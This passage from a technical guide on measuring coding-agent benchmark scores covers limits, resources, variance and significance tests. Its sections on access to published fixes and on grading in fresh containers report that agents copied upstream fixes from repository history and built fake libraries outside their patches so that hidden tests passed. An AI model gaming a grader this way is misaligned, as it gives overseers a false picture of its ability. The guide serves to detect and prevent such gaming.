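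The clearest sign of a binding limit is the logged reason each attempt ended. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that most failures of its 32B model ended at the cost or turn limit. It also estimates the effect of lower turn limits from a single run of up to 75 steps, by counting a success at a given limit only if the attempt finished within that many steps. This requires no extra runs, but it can't show what a higher limit would add. It also assumes that the agent would act the same under a tighter limit, which may be wrong if the scaffold shows the agent its remaining budget. In the code-reuse study, the researchers showed agents a count of commands used because they otherwise tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

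Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that runs out of time. Zhou and colleagues count any attempt that exceeds two hours as unresolved, while Dan and colleagues grade whatever patch exists when the time runs out. On Pro V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 issues, and 65 of those patches passed. If all 78 had counted as unresolved, its score would have been 84.7% instead of 94.9%.

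### Number of attempts

A system that chooses among several patches should be compared with one that has the same number of attempts, or at least a similar budget. The logs of a single-attempt run contain one trajectory (the record of the agent's actions) per issue. Several trajectories for an issue, or far more tokens than the published trajectory accounts for, suggest that the system made more than one attempt.

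Retries after a failed grade are harder to justify. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at low effort and retries at the highest effort only if an external check rejects the result. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K3 scored 84.3% with this policy, compared with 73.0% at max effort alone. Sun and colleagues present the policy as one for users who have a reliable check, and it makes sense for them. But on a benchmark the check is the hidden grader, so the result is close to pass@2 and shouldn't be compared with ordinary resolved rates.

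### Memory and processors

An agent runs programs, so its score depends partly on the computer it runs on. A container usually has two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. If the container exceeds the hard limit, the system kills it, even if the agent needed the extra memory only for a moment.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a post from February 2026, measures the effect of container resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. The benchmark's 89 tasks include compiling software and fitting statistical models rather than resolving GitHub issues, and they often need more memory than a typical bug fix. Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. It had set each container's guaranteed resources and hard limit to the same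 value, while the leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

Anthropic then tried six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts at the strictest setting, which enforced the benchmark's recommended resources as a hard limit. They affected 2.1% with three times those resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

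Most of that gain came from agents using methods that had been impossible with less memory, rather than from fewer crashes. Going from the strictest setting to three times the resources changed the success rate no more than chance would, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit after that lowered errors by only 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of Python libraries, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with the standard library and could work within the limit. The choice of limit can therefore change which model looks better.

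Anthropic also ran a smaller test on SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each of 227 issues. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points, or about eight issues in a set of 500. That is still about half of a three-point gain. The 6-point figure comes from Terminal-Bench and shouldn't be applied to GitHub issues.

Killed containers and failed installations are the usual signs of too little memory. A slow machine can also make runs more likely to hit their time limits, and the sign of this is that the same commands take longer. Anthropic's staff have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when it is busy, but they haven't measured this formally.

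More processors can lower a score if the test software isn't configured for them. In SWE-Bench Pro, a tool that runs Python tests in parallel set its number of workers automatically. It started as many as 128 on small test files and crashed without running any tests. Dan and colleagues capped it at four workers on 239 issues.

Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount of resources and the hard limit, with a gap large enough to allow short peaks in use but too small to change the score noticeably. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach. For version 4.0, they followed Anthropic's method and ran the tasks with generous resources before choosing the limits. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours per task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical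 Report* (2026) lists its SWE-Bench Pro settings as 4 processors, 16 GiB of memory, 4.5 hours and 250 turns. But some models ran in Claude Code and others in OpenHands, so their scaffolds differed even though their resources matched.

### Access to the published fix

Benchmarks made from old GitHub issues use problems whose fixes are already public. An agent with internet access, or with a copy of the repository that includes later history, may find the fix and copy it. Unlike training contamination, this happens during the run, and evaluators can largely prevent it.

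In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Jain compared ordinary runs with runs in which the agent had no access to the original history and could use the network only to install packages. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison on their 44 issues, with each model at the highest effort setting they tested.

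| Model | Issues | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Pro | – | – | under 1 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 from Pro | 93.2% | 70.5% | 22.7 |
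| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 from Pro | 84.1% | 56.8% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44 from Pro | 84.1% | 72.7% | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 from Pro | 79.5% | 50.0% | 29.5 |

The first six rows are from Jain and the last four from Sun and colleagues, who also tested four other models that fell by 11.4 to 27.3 points. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer 2.5 and promotes its own benchmark of private code. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro in Jain's comparison, and Sun and colleagues found the same general pattern with different models.

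These drops are large enough to change rankings. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 Max by 2.8 points with open access but trails it by 4.5 points with restricted access. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash tie on the 44 issues with open access, but DeepSeek leads by 16 points when access is restricted.

Access can also distort how much extra effort appears to help. With open access, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.4% of the issues at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh, but with restricted access it did no better at xhigh than at low effort. The logs show that the model read the published fix on 15.9% of the issues at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, which likely explains the gain. An evaluator could easily have mistaken that gain for better reasoning.

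A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one itself. In Jain's experiment, an automated auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts on Pro, or about 400 issues, had retrieved the fix. With restricted access, the model resolved only about 103 fewer issues, so it could apparently resolve most of the 400 by itself. Dan and colleagues report a similar result for another run, in which a leading model copied the fix on 351 issues that it resolved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still resolved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the original 731 issues.

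SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate revision of Pro by another research group, reports an even larger change. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 171 issues, or 23.4 points if the comparison covered all 731. Some results would change on any rerun, as the 15 new passes illustrate.

Copying may not account for all of a drop, because restricted agents also lose online documentation and the project's older history, which a human developer could legitimately use. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. Jain generally found smaller drops for GPT models, but the scores of the three GPT-5.6 models that Sun and colleagues tested fell by 11 to 27 points. The models, issues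 and prompts differed, so no single correction will work for every published score.

Tests meant to measure bug fixing need the access restrictions, though some companies may also want to test agents with full internet access because customers use them that way. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its containers, so old and new scores may come from runs with different access. Evaluators can check the logs for visits to code-hosting sites, reads of later history, and patches that closely match the published fix.

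The tests for 32 issues in Pro V2 download software, so blocking the network at every stage could make correct patches fail. Dan and colleagues therefore open the network during setup and grading, but allow the agent to reach only the model.

### Grading in a fresh container

The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its hidden tests in the container where the agent had just worked. An agent can change things there besides the project's source code, such as installed programs and libraries. Those changes can affect the tests even though they aren't in the patch.

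For Pro V2, Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it in a new container built from the original image, and run the hidden tests there. A patch that relies on anything the agent changed outside the patch now fails. They also grade the patch in the agent's old container. If the two results disagree, they grade it in two more new containers and take the majority result from the three new containers.

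Testing the patches in fresh containers caught several false passes. When agents couldn't download a library they needed, some created a fake version outside the patch, so the patch passed in the agent's own container but failed in a fresh one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three issues, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling did it too.

Grading in the container where the agent worked can also cause accidental failures. Dan and colleagues graded this way in their comparison of three scaffolds on Pro V2. In 13 attempts, the grader crashed because the agent had rebuilt part of the software with a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. All 13 were in Pi or OpenCode, so the crashes slightly lowered the scores of those two scaffolds but didn't affect mini-SWE-agent's.

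SWE-bench's standard grader receives only a patch and has its own container, so it already avoids most of these problems. But a fresh container doesn't expose a fake library inside the patch itself, so Dan and colleagues also check the patches for signs of one.

### Crashed and missing attempts

Suppose a system passes 380 issues on Verified, fails 97, and has no result for the other 23 because of crashes. Its resolved rate is 76.0% if the evaluator divides by all 500 issues, or 79.7% if only the 477 with a result count. A competitor that passes 390 of the 500 scores 78.0%. That is two points ahead under the first rule and 1.7 points behind under the second, so the 23 missing results could determine which system ranks higher.

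OpenAI used 477 issues when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. An evaluator can reasonably leave issues out if it chooses them beforehand and omits the same ones for every system. Leaving out issues because their runs crashed is riskier, since hard issues tend to produce longer attempts, which have more chances to fail.

Zhou and colleagues had complete records from two models for 466 of the 500 Verified issues. The other 34 made up 2% of the easy issues, 9% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. They used the 466 to study cost but reported resolved rates on all 500, which was sensible because the 466 were slightly easier on average.

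A crash or timeout can be the evaluator's fault or the system's. If the model provider rejects requests because there are too many, the evaluator should fix the problem and try again. If the agent starts a program that never ends, the timeout is part of its performance. When Epoch AI tested model providers, it retried errors up to three times and then scored them as failures, which substantially lowered the results for providers that often refused requests. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain.

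*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists its errors by type and explains how it scored them. Five Terminal-Bench tasks ran out of time during testing for both systems in the comparison. The researchers reran one of these tasks with an empty patch, and the tests finished within the normal limit. This suggested that the environment worked and that the systems' patches had caused the timeouts, so the researchers kept all five tasks in the analysis.

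The same rule for reruns should apply to every system. In their scaffold comparison, Dan and colleagues reran a failed attempt once if it had hit the time limit or an infrastructure failure. This can raise scores a little, especially for scaffolds that often run out of time. They applied the rule to all nine combinations of model and scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had chosen reruns by hand.

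### Settings to match and publish

Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers whether a change requires new runs. They have to run the systems again if the agent's environment or resources change, but they can regrade the saved work if only the grader changes. The same distinction is useful for GitHub issues if evaluators keep every patch and log and publish the settings below.

| Setting | What to publish | Signs of a mismatch in the logs |
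|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Setting, model version, provider and API | Different numbers of tokens or model calls |
| Turn, token and cost limits | Every limit, and whether unfinished patches count | Attempts that end at a limit |
| Time limits | Limits per command and per issue, and number of parallel attempts | Timeouts, or slower responses |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per issue, selection method and retry rule | Extra trajectories or unexplained token use |
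| Memory and processors | Guaranteed amounts and hard limits | Killed containers or failed installations |
| Network access | What is reachable during setup, work and grading | Visits to code-hosting sites, or failed downloads |
| Repository history | Container version and latest commit included | Reads of commits made after the issue |
| Grading | Grader version, and whether the container is fresh | Verdicts that change in a fresh container |
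| Crashed and missing attempts | Number of issues in the denominator, list of errors and rerun rule | Issues with no patch or no result |

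## Repeating runs to measure chance variation

Two runs of the same system with the same settings rarely get the same score, as repeated runs of SWE-agent on Lite showed. Evaluators have to know how much scores vary by chance before they can credit a gain of a few points to a new design.

### Why scores vary even at temperature 0

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

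In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the order of the additions changes with the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which evaluators using a company's API can't control.

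Rounding changes the text only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all near-ties. In a test of three number formats, it changed at 320 positions (about 1%) with bfloat16, a common format that keeps few digits, and at none with 32-bit numbers. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, half the runs would diverge within about 70 tokens.

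Larger batches don't necessarily change a model's output more than smaller ones. In a small test with the model Qwen3-8B, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a batch of 8 changed the output from token 58 onward, while batches of 32 and 128 left it unchanged.

A changed token matters more in an agent's run than in a short answer, because the model later reads its own earlier text and the output of every command it ran. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated 150 function-calling tasks, each needing only one model response, ten times at temperature 0. At most 2.7% of the tasks ever switched between right and wrong.

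*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces how two runs on the same issue diverged. The issue, django-9296, is a request for a way to loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator`, the Django class that splits long lists into pages. The model Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0 and wrote the same first 93 tokens both times. From token 94, it wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and resolved the issue.

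The different searches may not have caused the misplaced method, since the first run had found the right file and could have made the mistake later for another reason. But the runs diverged after a trivial difference in wording and ended with opposite grades.

### Sixty thousand attempts on Verified

The Django runs come from a much larger experiment, which Bjarnason and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with further training on coding) and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and the researchers' own nano-agent, and in each scaffold at both the recommended temperature and 0. They ran each of these 12 combinations ten times on the 500 Verified issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

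The table gives the average resolved rate, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures, in percentage points, how much a single run typically differs from the average.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
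| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, so an unlucky first run and a lucky second one could easily look like a three-point improvement. But chance can't explain why Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

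Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. It may not have increased it either, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 delayed the point where runs diverged. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median divergence point moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in an agent's work. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so it is a poor way to make scores more stable.

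All three models score well below the current leaders, and there is less evidence on how much newer models vary. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, ran several newer models three times each. The standard deviation of their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but newer models evidently still vary, some much more than others.

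### The variance of a score

Scores vary because the system may be lucky or unlucky on a given issue, and because the benchmark may happen to contain easier or harder issues than another set of the same kind. To combine these two effects, statisticians add their variances (the squares of their standard deviations).

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of resolving each issue, near 1 for easy issues and near 0 for hard ones. Let *B* be the variance of *p* between issues. A single attempt scores 1 if it resolves the issue and 0 if it doesn't, so the score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Let *W*, the within-issue variance, be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all issues.

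If the system attempts each issue *m* times, the luck partly averages out and *W* shrinks to *W* ÷ *m*. *B* stays the same, because a hard issue is just as hard on the tenth attempt. The average result on one randomly chosen issue therefore has a variance of *B* + *W* ÷ *m*. Averaging over *n* independently chosen issues divides this by *n*:

**variance of the score = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × m)**

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this split for language model tests in general, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents.

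Issues that a system always or never resolves add nothing to *W*. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 16.

For a single run, *B* and *W* add up to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average resolved rate as a fraction. At 35%, the sum is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Dividing by 500 issues gives 0.000455, and the square root is 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. This is the standard error, the standard deviation we would expect in the score if the test were repeated with new issues each time. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 31% to 39%.

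Repeated runs on the same issues show how much of the variation is due to chance. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored close to 35%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That makes *W* about 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125 and leaves 0.115 for *B*, so the two are almost equal.

| Runs | Standard error on these 500 issues | Standard error for issues like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
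| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

The split of variance between questions and repeated runs can be different on other benchmarks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of general assistants. Differences between questions made up 30% of the variance for GPT-4o on the hardest level and 77% for GPT-5 on the easiest. More runs per question would therefore improve GPT-4o's estimate much more than GPT-5's.

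### These 500 issues or issues like them

Which column of standard errors to use depends on whether the comparison is meant to cover only these 500 issues or other issues like them. On these 500 alone, the only source of error is chance variation between runs, so enough runs will settle whether a system is better. Extending the comparison to similar issues adds error from the choice of issues, and no number of runs will bring the standard error below 1.5 points.

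Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which scores don't change between runs. On a set of 100 true-or-false questions, one model always gets 50 right and another always gets 52. The second is certainly better on those questions, but a different set of 100 could easily reverse the order, because each model's total would typically vary by about five from set to set.

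Wang thinks only the particular questions matter in a few cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions. Someone choosing a coding agent usually wants to know how it will do on other code, not just on the issues tested. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which ran Claude Opus 4.8 up to four times on all 500 issues, makes the same distinction and says that its repetitions measure only the noise between runs.

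Evaluators who can run only a limited number of attempts should usually test more issues before repeating any. With the values of *B* and *W* from DeepSWE-preview, 500 attempts give a standard error of 2.1 points if they cover 500 issues once each, but 3.7 points if they cover 100 issues five times each.

A common mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate issue. Ten runs on 500 issues make 5,000 attempts, and using 5,000 in the formula for a single run gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is too large for the score on these 500 issues, where the standard error is 0.5, and far too small for the score on similar issues, where it is 1.6. Miller warns against pooling attempts like this. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it at one point, although it conflicts with their own variance formula. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues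 (2026) ran each model five times on Verified and calculated confidence intervals over all 2,500 attempts. Unless their calculation groups the five attempts at each issue, those intervals are too narrow to apply to new issues.

The larger standard error is also calculated as if the issues were independent, but all of Verified comes from 12 repositories. A system that works well on Django code will tend to resolve many of the Django issues. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on one reading test. A standard error of 2.1 points is therefore probably too low for issues from other repositories.

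### Disturbances that affect the whole run

The standard error from a single run already includes independent luck, because *s*(1 − *s*) contains both *B* and *W*. Adding the 1.5 points of variation between runs to the 2.1-point standard error would count that luck twice.

The formula doesn't account for anything that affects many issues at once. Suppose the model's API is slow one evening, and timeouts lower the system's chance of resolving each issue by two percentage points. The score will be about two points too low, but the standard error will hardly change. Nine more runs that evening won't reveal the problem, since they will all be low by the same amount.

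Such disturbances can be large. Gupta and colleagues found that several factors, including the speed of the model server and the number of containers sharing a machine, each moved Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points. The model itself may also change between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names, but they point out that a hosting company can change what runs behind a name at any time. Spreading the runs over several days and alternating between the two systems makes it less likely that a disturbance will affect only one system.

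If runs vary more than independent chance on each issue would explain, something may have disturbed whole runs. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 resolved 22.3% of issues on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across ten runs. At that average, independent chance could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points, and only if every issue were equally hard. Issues differ in difficulty, so 1.8 is suspiciously high. But with only ten runs and 12 combinations examined, one such result could also be an accident.

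### How many runs a gain needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two systems *m* times each on the same issues and compares the averages. If both systems have the same standard deviation (SD) between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of SD × √(2 ÷ *m*). Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so researchers often use that as the threshold. For a real gain to pass the threshold 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *m* gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

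**m ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD ÷ gain)²**

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gain of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, or 9 runs of each system. Halving the gain to 1 point requires four times as many, which is 35.3, or 36 runs. Both results match Bjarnason and colleagues' published table. A 3-point gain needs 4 runs, or a few more in practice, because the formula assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation in advance.

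| Gain | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These run counts are for a fixed set of issues, so even 36 runs of each system can only show that one is better on these 500 issues. Repeated runs are also expensive, since comparing two systems on Verified takes 9,000 attempts with nine runs each and 36,000 with 36 runs each.

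Published comparisons often use fewer runs. *SWE-Edit* (2026) reports 72.0% on Verified for a new way of editing code and 69.9% for its baseline, based on three runs of each. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that 2.1-point gain would be only 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold. But the new system scored exactly 72.0% in all three runs, which would be very unlikely if it varied that much. So the gain on these issues is probably real, although three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

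Near the top of the scale, scores vary less from run to run, but the gaps between systems are also smaller. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% on Verified. At that score, if chance affects each issue independently, the standard deviation between runs is at most 0.8 points. Confirming Claude Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro could take up to 28 runs of each system.

Comparisons on a single task are much noisier, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings. When they compared pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A team that tries two agents on one of its own tasks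 will therefore learn little about which is better.

### pass@k and pass^k

An average resolved rate of 50% could mean that a system always resolves the same half of the issues, or that it has a 50% chance of resolving each one. Two other measures distinguish these cases. pass@*k* estimates how often at least one of *k* attempts at an issue succeeds, and pass^*k* estimates how often all *k* succeed.

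Suppose the system attempts each issue *m* times and resolves issue *i* in *c* of them. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* attempts out of *a*. For that issue:

**pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)**

**pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)**

The first formula subtracts the share of possible selections in which every attempt failed. The second counts the selections in which every attempt succeeded. The benchmark's score is the average over all issues.

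For example, suppose a system attempts three issues four times each and resolves them 4, 2 and 0 times. There are C(4, 2) = 6 ways to choose two of the four attempts. For the second issue, one of those six pairs contains two failures and one contains two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Both measures are 1 for the first issue and 0 for the third. Averaged over the three issues, pass@1 is 50%, pass@2 is 61% and pass^2 is 39%.

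Bjarnason and colleagues report these values at the recommended temperatures:

| System | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of resolving every issue, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. The real values are much closer together because DeepSWE-preview resolves some issues almost every time and others almost never. Still, it has a 15.5% to 52.9% chance of resolving more than a third of the issues, and five attempts at those would give mixed results. The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 percentage points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

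Newer systems show similar gaps. On the 45 issues used by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own scaffold resolved an average of 70.6% per run over four runs, but 88.9% at least once. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work other than resolving issues, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs (pass@3) was two to three times the share solved in all three (pass^3).

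pass@*k* describes what a system could achieve if someone could always recognize a correct patch. A real selector can fall well short of that, as Agentless did on Lite. pass^*k* is more useful to a team that wants to let an agent work unsupervised, since it measures how often the agent can be trusted to succeed every time.

### The bias of reporting the best run

A developer who runs a system several times and publishes only the highest score overstates its resolved rate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true rate, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that adds 1.7 or 2.3 points to the score without any change to the system. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, but its best run scored 37.0%. If that best run were compared with a baseline's average or single run, the extra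 2.6 points would appear to come from a better design.

This differs from pass@*k*, which takes the best attempt at each issue and whose name indicates that several attempts were allowed. Readers of a leaderboard can't tell whether a score comes from the only run or the best of ten. The bias can also arise without intent to mislead. A team that changes a prompt ten times, tests each version once and keeps the highest score has selected partly for luck, and its score may rise even if none of the changes helped.

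The highest score may also come from a run that broke the rules. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, used data in forbidden ways.

Keeping the best of several attempts is fine if a separate test measures the result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the rule-breaking attempts, used one set of flights to choose the best of three programs, and scored the winner on another million flights that the agents had never seen. On those flights, the chosen programs were better than those from a single attempt. A coding benchmark can do the same by running the chosen version on fresh issues and reporting the new score, whether it is higher or lower.

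## Testing whether two scores differ

Suppose an old agent resolves 375 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (75%) and a new agent resolves 390 (78%), each in one run under matched conditions. Whether luck could explain the three-point difference depends on which issues each agent resolved, and the totals don't show that.

### Counting the issues on which two agents disagree

Only the discordant issues, which one agent resolves and the other doesn't, can show which agent is better. A two-by-two table separates them from the rest:

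| | New agent resolves | New agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent resolves | 352 | 23 (*b*) | 375 |
| Old agent fails | 38 (*c*) | 87 | 125 |
| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

The new agent gained 38 issues and lost 23, which leaves the net gain of 15.

Many other tables fit the same totals. The agents could disagree on as few as 15 issues, all resolved by the new agent, or on as many as 235, with the new agent resolving 125 and the other 110. The first table would be very strong evidence for the new agent and the second almost none. The 61 discordant issues in this example are realistic, since a September 2026 audit by Liu and colleagues found a median of 61 between neighboring entries in the top thirty of the Verified leaderboard.

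McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only *b* and *c*. As *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains, it starts from the assumption that the two systems are equally likely to win each discordant item, like the two sides of a fair coin. The exact version adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one:

**p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] ÷ 2^(b + c)**

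Here *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*a*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *a*. For 23 and 38, *p* is about 0.07, so 61 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05, and this *p* is slightly above that. The calculation assumes that the agents are equally good, so *p* is not the probability that they are.

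Other versions of the test replace the exact sum with an approximation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons on 500 questions and found the exact test slightly cautious, typically detecting 76% of real differences compared with 79% for the standard approximation. The versions can disagree near the threshold. For two models that differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, the approximation gave *p* = 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. Researchers should therefore choose a version before they see the results.

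### How large a gap has to be

A lead is significant if it exceeds roughly 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) issues. With 61 discordant issues, that is 15.3 issues, or about 3.1 points on Verified. The threshold is slightly higher under the exact test. An odd number of discordant issues can't produce an even lead, so the next possible split after 23 to 38 is 22 to 39, a lead of 17 issues or 3.4 points, with *p* about 0.04.

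Someone who has only the two totals must use an unpaired comparison, which treats the agents as if they had attempted different sets of 500 issues. The gain then has a 95% margin of error of 5.3 points, giving an interval from -2.3 to +8.3. A paired comparison, made issue by issue, narrows the margin to about 3.1 points without any extra runs. Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

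The fewer issues the agents disagree on, the smaller the gap that the test can detect:

| Discordant issues out of 500 | Approximate gap needed | First split that passes the exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 points | 15 to 5 (2.0 points) |
| 40 | 2.5 | 27 to 13 (2.8) |
| 61 | 3.1 | 39 to 22 (3.4) |
| 100 | 3.9 | 61 to 39 (4.4) |

The runs of SWE-Bench Pro V2 by Dan and colleagues, in which the same models used several scaffolds, include some good examples. Each row compares two scaffolds on the same 642 issues:

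| Model | Scaffolds | Issues only the first resolved | Issues only the second resolved | Gap in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent and Pi | 20 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode and Pi | 17 | 6 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Inkling | OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent | 34 | 23 | 1.7 | 0.18 |

The lead is 11 issues in each of the last two rows. It passes the test with 23 discordant issues but clearly fails with 57. With Kimi K3, mini-SWE-agent resolved twice as many of the discordant issues as Pi did, but there were only 30 of them, too few for the difference to pass the test.

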